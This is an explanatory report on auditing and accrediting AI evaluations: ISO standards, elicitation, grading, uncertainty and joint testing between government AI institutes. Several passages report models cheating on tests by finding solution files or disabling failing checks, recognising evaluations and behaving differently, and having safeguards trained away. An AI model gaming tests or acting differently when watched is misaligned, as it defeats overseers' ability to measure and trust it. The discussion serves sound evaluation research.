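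An auditor could find the second fault from the test plan alone, using the same kind of arithmetic as for sampling complaint files. If the attempts are independent and the true leak rate is 1.5%, which is above the company's limit, the chance of a clean result in 200 attempts is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team would need about 300 clean attempts to rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

The blunt prompts are a harder case. Control A.6.2.4 doesn't help the auditor much, because its wording requires only that the company document its tests and its criterion, and the company has done so. Clause 9.1 requires methods that give valid results, but the company could argue that this applies to measuring the management system, not the assistant. Clause 8.3 gives the auditor a stronger argument. If the company's own risk assessment lists people who try to trick the assistant, and the tests contain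 no tricks, the company hasn't verified that its treatment of that risk works. ISO/IEC 42006 supports this argument, since the audit's objectives include ensuring that the client has identified the controls its risks require.

If the risk assessment doesn't mention such people, she has to challenge it. She would need to know how attackers behave and be confident enough to tell the company's engineers that they have missed something. She would also have to work quickly, because the company's 12 auditor days must cover seven clauses and up to 38 controls. If she and her colleagues divided the time evenly, they would have about two hours for each, and some of that time is needed to write the report.

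Even if she does raise a nonconformity, she can't tell the company to write trickier prompts. If the certification body treats the fault as minor, the company can get its certificate with only a plan for better tests. A test that can't detect the main risk is surely a major fault, but the company would no doubt argue that it's minor.

The auditor is unlikely to find the prompts in the training data. ISO/IEC 42006 anticipates that auditors may need raw data, but it doesn't require them to search it, and most wouldn't know to look. No clause requires them to try the assistant themselves either, although posing as a bank employee for five minutes might reveal more than the signed test record.

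After certification, the company may release several new versions before the next annual visit. It must tell the certification body about major changes to its management system, but a new model that went through the usual procedure might not count as one. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance programme to the risks of the company's AI systems, and to justify that programme. A strict body could use this requirement to look at the tests for every major release, while a lenient one could probably justify an ordinary yearly audit.

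### Does ISO/IEC 42001 only certify paperwork?

This example might suggest that the certificate rewards good record-keeping. The company writes its own policy, decides how much risk it will accept and sets its own objectives, and the auditors then check whether it has met them. A company with modest objectives may well find this easier than one with ambitious ones. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, by Bureau Veritas, which sells the certificates, promises independent verification of "effective processes". AWS reports that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings, but an outsider can't tell whether that reflects an excellent system or an undemanding audit.

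Defenders of the standard can reply that auditors do more than read documents. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to interview staff and observe work, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to determine whether the system is effective. They can find faults that no test of a model would reveal, such as that nobody has the authority to delay a release, or that a serious complaint sat for months in the inbox of someone who had left. A management system also carries over to the next version of the model, while a test report covers only the version tested. American sites certified to ISO 14001 have a better pollution record, which offers some support for certifying management systems, though it may only reflect which sites sought certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a comparable record.

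The reply is convincing about organisations but not about models. A good audit can show that a developer looks for problems and acts on those it finds. But auditors rely on interviews and records, which can't show how often the assistant leaks data unless somebody has measured it properly. Changing the auditors' accreditation standard wouldn't fix that. Auditors with more technical skill would catch more weak tests, but it would probably help more if auditors had to ask what evidence the company has that its testers are competent and its test methods valid, as ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a laboratory. ISO/IEC 42001 requires competent staff in general terms, but neither it nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires tests by an accredited laboratory.

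Some sellers promise much more than this. Aventra claims in a press release that its certified framework lets business customers "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to make misleading statements about their certification, and requires certification bodies to act against such statements. A bank that skipped its review of the assistant because of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would know that its supplier had a release procedure, but not that the tests consisted of 200 old prompts.

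## Does the laboratory standard fit external evaluators of AI models?

ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for testing laboratories, fits the measuring part of an external evaluator's work fairly well, such as testing how often an AI assistant supplied to a bank leaks data. The standard sets no minimum size for a laboratory, so it doesn't exclude a team of six researchers who rent their computers by the hour. But it provides little guidance on the evaluator's dealings with the developer, which often determine whether the measurement is useful.

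Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks, each asking it to find a security flaw in a piece of software, and the model solves 60. The developer has promised to add safeguards if the model can solve more than 35% of such tasks. The main technical clauses of ISO/IEC 17025 would apply roughly like this:

| Clause | At the kettle laboratory | At the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 Personnel | Authorise a technician to run the boiling test | Authorise people separately to write prompts, run tasks and interpret results |
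| 6.3 Facilities | Keep draughts off the bench | Run each task on an isolated computer, without internet access unless the task needs it |
| 6.4 Equipment | Calibrate the sensor | Check the software that runs the tasks and any model that grades the answers |
| 6.5 Traceability | Link the sensor to the national temperature reference | No established equivalent |
| 6.6 Outside services | Check the calibration laboratory | Check the cloud company that runs the model |
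| 7.2 Methods | Validate the infrared camera | Show that the tasks measure the skill named in the report |
| 7.4 Test items | Label and store the kettle | Record the model version and settings, and watch for changes |
| 7.5 Records | Keep the raw readings | Keep full transcripts and the version of the code |
| 7.6 Uncertainty | Combine sensor, contact and boiling errors | Allow for the choice of tasks, variation between runs and grading errors |
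| 7.7 Routine checks | Measure the shelf kettle every month | Rerun a model that never changes |
| 7.8 Reporting | Report 48.0 ± 2.3 °C | Report 60 of 200, with an interval and the conditions |

### What is the test item?

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify the test item unambiguously, and an AI model's name isn't enough to do that. A laboratory testing a kettle can label it and lock it in a cupboard, but an AI evaluator may never receive the model and may instead send prompts over the internet to computers that the developer controls.

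NTI (2026), an American non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes the test item more fully in the work programme of a group on biological evaluations. The test item includes the underlying model and any system prompts (standing instructions), inference settings (such as how long the model may reason), scaffolding (software that lets the model work in repeated steps), tools and safeguards.

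Any of these can change the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) consists of government AI institutes from ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that two cloud companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it. Answers can also vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The guide tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their own code and all the settings.

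If the evaluator leaves the model's safeguards on and the model refuses 80 of the 200 tasks, the score mostly reflects the safeguards. If the developer turns them off, the score measures what the model can do for someone who gets past them. For tests of a complete system, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends testing with the kind of access end users have, in an environment that reflects real use. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but they test different items, so a report can't use one score for both.

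All of this fits easily within the standard. An accredited evaluator would have to keep a more precise description of the model than accompanies many published scores, and notice if the developer replaced the model during the evaluation.

### Validating a benchmark

A laboratory that follows a standard method only has to verify that it can perform that method. AI evaluators can seldom do this because few standard methods exist. NIST, the American standards institute, has outlined a general standard for AI testing that does not prescribe methods because they are changing so fast. The AI Standards Hub describes an ISO/IEC specification on the quality of AI systems that sets no exact metrics or thresholds. An evaluator therefore has to validate its own method or find evidence that a published benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) suits the purpose.

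For the security tasks, the evaluator would start by defining what it wants to measure. "Skill at finding security flaws" is a broad claim, and if all 200 tasks use short programs in one language, the evidence supports a much narrower one. The Network advises evaluators to inspect tasks by hand, explain why they chose them and state what the tasks leave out. Evaluators should also check the difficulty. If nearly every good model scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, the results can't show which model is better. A human baseline helps readers judge whether 30% is a high score.

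The grading needs its own validation. Many evaluators use a second language model to mark the answers, and the Network wants them to compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose the grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 15% of the correct ones. A recorded rate of 0.30 then implies a true rate of 0.30 / 0.85 ≈ 0.353, which is over the developer's limit. If the grader's provider updates it, the evaluator has in effect changed its measuring instrument and must validate it again.

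Evaluators also have to adjust prompts and tools to get the best performance out of a model, which they call elicitation. If they make these adjustments on the same tasks they report, they may just be finding prompts that suit those tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Network therefore recommends three separate sets: a handful of tasks for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. A very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. Related tasks should presumably stay in the same set, or the evaluator will have practised on near copies of the final test.

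Even a clean result on good tasks may be weak evidence of safety outside the test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download. Meta measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove its safeguards through further training. The measurement might have been accurate for the model as released and still a poor guide to the risk.

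A laboratory may have to revalidate a method that it changes. In AI evaluation, the method can stay the same while the models change, and test tasks that leak onto the internet may end up in the next model's training data, a problem that doesn't arise with products such as kettles. An accreditation body would have to insist on fresh evidence that the method is valid for each generation of models, although the standard doesn't clearly require it.

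### Can anyone validate red-teaming?

In red-teaming, people or automated tools attack a system to find its weaknesses. Running 1,000 fixed attacks and counting the successes is an ordinary test, and an evaluator can validate it much like a benchmark. It is harder to validate the work of an expert who invents each new attack after studying the system's last reply.

An evaluator could test its red teams with planted weaknesses, for example by training a model to reveal a secret in 20 different situations and counting how many a team finds within a week. If one team found 16 and another found six, the method would depend heavily on who applied it. An accreditation body could then tie the accreditation to examiners who keep passing a check, as UKAS suggests for laboratories that classify smells. But planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score is only modest evidence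 of a team's ability.

When a red team finds nothing, the result is also hard to interpret. For the bank assistant, about 300 attempts without a leak ruled out a leak rate above 1%, but only because the attempts were independent. An expert's attempts aren't independent, since each depends on the last, and 300 failures along one line of attack are weak evidence about another. The inspection standard suits this kind of free search better than the laboratory standard does.

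### What could stand in for traceability?

A count of solved tasks has no physical unit that can be traced to a national metrology institute. The evaluator still needs some assurance that another laboratory would get the same count, so it would have to rely on one of the other references that ISO/IEC 17025 allows.

A preserved model could partly serve as a reference material. Several institutes might archive a model with downloadable weights, agree on the settings and establish that it solves about 90 of the 200 tasks, give or take ten. An evaluator that got 61 would know something was wrong with its setup. The Network already suggests a rougher check, which is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. That can expose a badly configured model, but the developer's scores aren't an independent reference.

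A reference model would also be an imperfect check on an evaluator, because prompts that work well for an old model may work badly for a new one. A perfect result on the reference model wouldn't prove that the evaluator got the best performance from the model it was hired to test.

The other option is to treat the benchmark like Rockwell hardness, where the procedure defines the quantity, so that a score would mean only "performance on this procedure". Engineers accept this for hardness because they have long experience of how hard and soft metals behave in use. Nobody has comparable experience of what a score of 0.30 on a set of security tasks predicts about attacks, so the agreement that the standard requires is missing.

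### Working out the uncertainty

The observed rate is p = 60/200 = 0.30. If the tasks are a random sample of independent tasks from the kind that matters, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.032

and the 95% interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.032 ≈ 0.24 to 0.36

Under simple acceptance, the model's score of 0.30 is within the limit of 0.35. Under a rule with a full guard band, the model exceeds the limit, because adding the guard band of 0.06 to its score gives 0.36. To pass under that rule, it could have solved at most 57 tasks. As with the kettle, the people at risk normally have no say in which rule applies.

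This calculation is too optimistic if the tasks resemble one another. Suppose they come in 40 families of five, each about flaws in the same program, and the correlation between results within a family is ρ = 0.3. A model that understands the program tends to solve several of its tasks, and one that doesn't tends to fail several. With m tasks per family, the variance grows by the factor

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

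The standard error becomes 0.032 × √2.2 ≈ 0.048, and the interval widens to about 0.21 to 0.39. The 200 tasks carry as much information as 91 independent ones.

| Final test | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that the true rate is above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent tasks | 0.032 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 6% |
| 40 families of five related tasks | 0.048 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 15% |
| 50 independent tasks, with 150 used for tuning | 0.065 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 22% |

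The last column assumes normally distributed errors and no other information about the model. The bottom row shows how good practice puts an evaluator with only 200 tasks in total at a disadvantage. The evaluator would need about 323 independent tasks, or 710 in families of five, for an observed rate of 0.30 to pass with a guard band.

Running the same tasks many times doesn't solve this problem, because repeated attempts at one task don't show how the model would do on others. Ten runs of 200 tasks give 2,000 results, and treating them all as independent would produce an interval of 0.28 to 0.32, which is too narrow. Repetition is still useful for showing how much the model's answers vary. Paskov and colleagues cite noisy results across ten runs of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

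The right interval depends on what the developer promised to act on. If that was the score on these particular 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and only variation between runs and errors in grading matter. If it was the model's skill at tasks "of this kind", the wider interval applies. An assessor should make the evaluator state which of the two it is reporting, because the score on these 200 tasks can be estimated much more precisely but is much less interesting than the model's skill at tasks of this kind.

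### Errors that the interval omits

All these intervals describe random error. They don't account for a mistake that pushes every result in the same direction, and adding tasks narrows the interval without correcting that mistake.

Weak elicitation is one such mistake. The model failed 140 tasks, perhaps because it lacked the skill, or perhaps because it misread the instructions, ran out of time or refused. If better prompts had turned 11 of those failures into successes, the rate would have been 71/200 = 0.355 and the model would have exceeded the limit. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities can therefore make a model appear safer by eliciting those abilities poorly.

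Reading transcripts helps, because refusals and formatting errors are often easy to spot. The evaluator could also give a second team another week to improve the prompts on the tuning tasks. If the score barely moved, that would be some evidence that the first effort was adequate. If it rose a lot, the first score measured the evaluator's effort as well as the model's ability.

Cheating inflates a model's results, because the evaluator records successes that the model didn't earn. Models have searched for answers online, found solution files left in the test environment and disabled checks that they were failing.

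A model that recognises a test is the hardest problem to account for. The Network notes that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation. Sometimes the model mentions this in its written reasoning, and the evaluator should report it. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet know how to measure that. Volkswagen's diesel cars caused a similar problem. Their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted, so even accurate laboratory measurements didn't show how much the cars polluted on the road.

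An accredited evaluator has to account for every significant source of uncertainty, so it couldn't report only the interval of 0.24 to 0.36. But it has little theory or experience for estimating the effect of test recognition. The best it can do is give the interval for sampling error and explain in words which other errors could be large enough to change the result.

### What must the report contain?

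An accredited evaluator would have to report the model's settings and describe the tasks, in addition to the usual details of a test report. Because uncertainty affects whether the model meets the 35% limit, the report would also need the uncertainty interval and, if it states a pass or a fail, the decision rule.

AI researchers have proposed reporting rules that call for more explanation of what results mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers chemical and biological benchmarks, recommends that developers explain how evaluation results inform their decisions. Under guidance from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, titled *What information should AI evaluators share?*, evaluators should specify why they developed a test, which risks it concerns and the contexts to which the results apply. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require this background, so a report could meet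 the standard without helping readers judge whether 0.30 is alarming.

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before testing begins and to separate the planned tests from any later exploration. Otherwise, an evaluator could try 20 analyses, report only the most striking one, and mislead people even if every calculation is correct. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome, so that a developer couldn't benefit from withholding information.

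A laboratory report has no expiry date, which is sensible for a product that changes little after testing, such as a kettle. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model version and the safeguards in use, and have the finding lapse when any condition no longer holds. ISO/IEC 17025 allows evaluators to do this but doesn't require it.

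### Access, time, danger and publication

An AI developer controls nearly everything that an evaluator needs, whereas a kettle maker can do little to stop a laboratory from testing a kettle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research that found that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that sending prompts and reading replies isn't enough for many rigorous audits. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

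*AEF-1*, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025), is the main attempt to set rules for this relationship. It was published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which the non-profit research group Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members also include METR, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The standard's full title refers to minimum operating conditions, so its emphasis differs from that of a laboratory standard.

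ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't specify how deep an evaluator's access should be. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on Stosz and colleagues, list types of access that include intermediate states of the system, which outsiders never see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends setting access rights by contract so that a developer can't restrict them during a review, but warns that evaluators can't foresee everything they will need. The laboratory standard does offer one protection. If an evaluator validated its method with access to the model's internal reasoning and the developer later withholds that access, the evaluator is no longer using the validated method and shouldn't report the result as accredited.

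The same argument applies to time. Stosz and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to confirm that it has the resources for a job before accepting it. An evaluator whose method needs ten days of elicitation couldn't compel the developer to wait, so it would have to refuse a three-day job or show that three days are enough.

The standard is poorly suited to evaluations that could cause harm. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, attackers could use the transcript as instructions. ISO/IEC 17025 requires complete records, so an evaluator that follows it would build up an archive of such transcripts. The standard protects them as the customer's confidential information, but doesn't require the stronger security that their contents need. Its rules on facilities cover conditions that could spoil a result, but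 not the risk that an AI agent leaves the test environment and attacks someone else's computers.

ISO/IEC 17025 treats results as confidential by default, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and be open about their findings, methods and access. However, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that evaluators have yet to settle how to share methods without helping people to reproduce dangerous capabilities. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators may also need to keep information from developers, since a developer that has the evaluation tasks can train on them. Accreditation could help, because an assessor bound by confidentiality can examine tasks that neither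 the developer nor the public may see.

ISO/IEC 17025 and the AI Evaluator Forum also differ on independence. The standard lets a developer's own laboratory obtain accreditation. The Forum says embedded evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Stosz and colleagues would bar people from an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company.

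Specific rules are easier to enforce than general ones, but they can leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it can't deal with evaluators who fear losing future access. AEF-1 also requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but doesn't expressly forbid control by one. ISO/IEC 17025 covers more of these cases in principle, because it requires a laboratory to keep looking for any relationship that threatens its impartiality. An assessor could ask about a pending job offer under that clause, but might not think to. The standard also sets no waiting period between jobs, whereas Brundage and colleagues would require one for moves in either direction between auditors and AI companies.

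An evaluator can follow both the laboratory standard and AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, already follows its own principles that build on AEF-1. Accreditation could add an outside check on its measurements without replacing those principles.

### Is any laboratory accredited for AI tests?

An accredited laboratory with "AI" in its name isn't necessarily accredited to test AI models. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) reports that a Polish facility gained accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 in June. The accreditation covers the security of internet-connected consumer devices, not AI models, and includes requirements such as having no universal default passwords.

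Another Polish laboratory belongs to the Łukasiewicz institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Accreditation Certificate of Testing Laboratory* (2025) dates its accreditation to 1 December 1999, so it didn't begin with tests of language models. The accredited tests are listed in a separate scope document, and the institute's name alone doesn't show whether they include AI tests.

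The closest examples are in software. SAMM, Malaysia's laboratory accreditation scheme, covers a laboratory that tests software quality and tries to break into systems. A2LA, an American accreditation body, has a programme for information technology but lists none for AI. An AI evaluator might still be able to apply. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a laboratory begins the process by choosing an accreditation body and defining the tests it wants in its scope.

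AI has entered accredited inspection sooner than accredited laboratory testing. ANAB (2025) announced that it had expanded the ISO/IEC 17020 scope of NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab to include standards for industrial, robotic and agricultural technology. Some national directory may list an accreditation for measuring what a language model can do, but none is well known, and evaluators such as METR built their reputations without one.

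### Would accreditation improve the tests or just their reputation?

Supporters can point out that an evaluator with a flexible scope could use a new test for accredited work as soon as it had validated the test. The standard would also catch many common faults, including unrecorded settings, unchecked graders and intervals calculated as if related tasks were independent. Paskov and colleagues warned that rigid standards could hold back a young field, but this standard leaves most technical choices to the laboratory.

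That freedom also worries critics, because the evaluator defines the intended use of its own method and a narrow definition is easy to satisfy. It could validate its 200 tasks as a measure of "success on these 200 tasks", pass the assessment and put an accreditation mark on a report that readers take as evidence about cyberattacks. Kalkar and colleagues similarly distinguish an evaluator's ability to apply a method from the method's ability to support a claim. They fear that a lucrative market will reduce evaluation to simple checklists. An assessor with a background in ordinary software testing might well approve such a checklist.

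The critics are right that accreditation is risky, mostly because it can suggest that a test shows more than it does. An accreditation body can reduce this risk by listing "success rate on software-flaw tasks, with stated tools and time" in an evaluator's scope instead of "cyber capability". Some readers will still take the accreditation mark to mean more than it does, as patients did with the CE mark on PIP's implants. Leaving the tests unchecked for that reason would still be a mistake, because developers already publish scores that look authoritative without any accreditation.

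### A supplement for AI laboratories

ISO and IEC could write an AI supplement to ISO/IEC 17025, much as ISO/IEC 42006 supplements the standard for management-system auditors. Laboratories that test IT security already have a supplement, ISO/IEC TS 23532, published in two parts in 2021. It adds requirements for laboratories that evaluate products against ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, and for those that test cryptographic modules against ISO/IEC 19790. These laboratories must still meet ISO/IEC 17025, and the supplement explains what general terms like competence and equipment mean in their field.

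An AI supplement could require evaluators to:

- describe the whole test item, including tools, settings and safeguards;
- keep tuning tasks separate from final ones, and record how much effort went into elicitation;
- run a reference model alongside each job, and recheck automated graders whenever they change;
- allow for related tasks in the uncertainty, and name any serious error they can't quantify;
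- secure dangerous transcripts and contain AI agents during tests;
- state what access and time they had, and which changes to the model would make the result out of date.

It should also set requirements for staff. Someone who runs benchmarks well may be poor at judging whether they measure anything useful, so the laboratory would need to authorise people for each task separately.

A supplement can require an evaluator to disclose that it had only three days and no access to the model's reasoning, but it can't make the developer give more time or access. It also wouldn't settle who chooses and pays the evaluator, or who may publish the results. A contract, a law or a rule like AEF-1 has to set those terms, and a regulator could require them alongside accreditation. Brundage and colleagues and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026)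 call for new accreditation arrangements for AI assessors, which could combine accreditation with those terms.

AI evaluators don't yet have the kind of published evaluation method that the security precedent relied on. The Common Criteria had been an international standard since 1999 and had such a method, so the 2021 supplement could build on years of shared practice. Kalkar and colleagues suggest starting with what an outside body can already verify, such as expertise and quality management, and adding validated methods as they emerge. Accreditation would then begin with automated tests that have clear right answers, such as whether the model found the flaw in a program. Open-ended red-teaming would stay out of scope until someone can show that different teams find the same weaknesses.

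## Do different evaluators of the same model get the same result?

Accredited laboratories have to compare their results with other laboratories', because a laboratory can account only for the errors it knows about. AI evaluators have rarely done this. In late 2024, government institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on the same kind of school maths problems, and the scores they recorded differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. The gap shrank to 1.6 points after the institutes read one another's code.

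### How a proficiency test scores its participants

ISO/IEC 17043 is the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests. The current edition dates from 2023, and the timetable in ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* gave organisers until 31 May 2026 to move to it. The final draft that ISO put to a vote requires the organiser to plan each test in writing, check that the test items are alike and stable, and justify the value it treats as correct. The organiser must also guard against participants colluding or falsifying results, and tell participants to treat the items as they would routine work.

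The z score, z = (x − X) / σ, again compares a participant's result x with the assigned value X. The organiser chooses σ, often to reflect how much accuracy users need. A score is acceptable if its absolute value is 2 or less, questionable if it is between 2 and 3, and unacceptable if it is 3 or more.

The En score uses the uncertainties that the parties themselves state:

En = (x − X) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

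U₁ is the expanded uncertainty of the participant's result, and U₂ is that of the assigned value. A score between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Two laboratories can also use En to compare their results by using one laboratory's result in place of X.

Suppose two evaluators give the same model the 200 software-flaw tasks from the earlier example. One reports a success rate of 0.30 ± 0.064 and the other 0.42 ± 0.068. Then

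En = (0.42 − 0.30) / √(0.064² + 0.068²) ≈ 1.3

The results differ by more than their stated uncertainties allow, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. They fall on opposite sides of the developer's limit of 0.35, so what happens to the model depends on which result is used.

An En score of 1.3 understates the disagreement. Most of each evaluator's interval covers variation from the choice of tasks, which can't explain the gap because both evaluators used the same tasks. If the intervals covered only the variation from repeating the test, and that was ±0.02 for each evaluator, En would rise to about 4.2.

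En can't show which evaluator is wrong. An organiser needs an assigned value to determine that. Suppose expert teams have established a value of 0.44 ± 0.03, and the organiser sets σ at 0.05.

| Reported result | z | En |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 ± 0.068 | −0.4 (acceptable) | −0.27 (acceptable) |
| 0.30 ± 0.064 | −2.8 (questionable) | −1.98 (unacceptable) |
| 0.30 ± 0.15 | −2.8 (questionable) | −0.92 (acceptable) |

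The bottom row shows that an evaluator can pass on En by reporting a very large uncertainty. The evaluator may be honest, but its result is too imprecise to be much use against a limit of 0.35. An organiser therefore has good reason to report both scores.

### Three institutes test one model

The maths comparison was part of a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages, but nobody repeated that part.

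| Institute | GSM8K: correct answers | SQuAD2.0: F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4% | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3% | Detailed instructions to reason in steps, no examples |

(The F1 score measures how well the model's answers match the reference answers.)

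For GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples. When the teams read the code and transcripts together, they traced the differences in their results to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's reply and how long a reply it allowed.

The pilot's published results don't define the ± figures. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, for which one standard error comes to 0.6 and 0.5 points, so that is probably what they are. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties, and En between the British and American results is then

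1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.0

which is borderline. Singapore gave no uncertainty for its first result, but the same calculation gives about ±1.7, and En against the American result would have been about 3.3.

The correction shows that comparing results exposes faults that a single evaluator can miss. But a customer normally hires only one evaluator, so a customer of Singapore's would have received the original figure of 89.9%. A proficiency test would also count the original figure, because participants submit their results before they see anyone else's.

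The SQuAD2.0 results, by contrast, differ because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and the American one spent extra time optimising its prompt. If the ± figures are standard errors here too, En between the British and American scores is about 9.4, but that doesn't necessarily mean either institute made a mistake. The British institute measured how the model performs with basic instructions, while the American one measured how it performs after an expert has worked on the prompt. A buyer who saw only the two scores, 73.3% and 82.7%, could not tell that the institutes had measured different things.

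### Later exercises had fewer independent runs

The institutes ran two larger exercises in 2025, but these were less useful as comparisons between evaluators. In the first, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), members agreed on prompts and software in advance. This saved them time in interpreting the results, but it also removed many of the differences that a proficiency test would try to measure.

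*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests more fully. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using up to 699 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, in slightly different computing environments. The other members mostly contributed translations and checked the replies by hand. These manual checks were not entirely repeatable, because annotators sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again.

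The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Britain led tests of hacking skills and ran them with Australia and, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Commission's AI Office.

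*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines what each of the ten members did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and Canada analysed results in Cantonese and Farsi, but neither has a documented model run in any exercise. The study, from November 2026, found no later published exercise. Several members have therefore taken part in joint testing, but it is still unknown whether they would get the same score as their partners.

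### What moves a score?

The hacking tests do show what can happen when evaluators choose different settings. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two downloadable models, labelled E and F. The agents attempted 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench, ten times each. The institutes first agreed on a common setup, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed different settings.

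| Change | What happened to the success rate |
|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, and Model F from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Extra instructions to reason in steps | On Intercode, Model E fell to 62.0% and Model F to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions with one example | On Intercode, Model E fell to 62.8% and Model F to 50.8% |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
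| One tool removed | Small falls, but token use on Intercode rose up to 120-fold |
| Token budget doubled | Almost no extra successes |

A statistical analysis of all the variations found a clear effect only for the choice of benchmark and for Model E's temperature. (The list of key findings mistakenly swaps the two models.) The drops of about five points after a prompt change could be due to chance. The institutes tried only two new prompts on two models, and neither prompt came from a long effort to improve a model's performance, so this result is less reassuring than it looks beside the SQuAD2.0 results.

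The finding about token budgets may not last either. Model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but more tokens didn't help because it kept repeating plans that had already failed. A more capable agent might use the extra tokens well, so evaluators can't assume that a limit that suited last year's model will suit a newer one. The Network's 2026 guide for evaluators cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger budgets led to higher success rates on hacking tasks.

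Luck matters too. Model F solved 57% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and for Model E the share was 49%. Evaluators can therefore get very different scores from identical transcripts, depending on how they count. If an agent solves a task on one attempt in five, its average success rate is 20%, but the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

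The average suits a developer who wants a reliable assistant. Someone worried about hackers may care more about the 89%, because a hacker can usually try again.

Grading caused more trouble in Singapore's tests of fraud and leaks. Two models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people judged the same transcripts. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a model sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished. In Mandarin, however, both models were stricter than the people.

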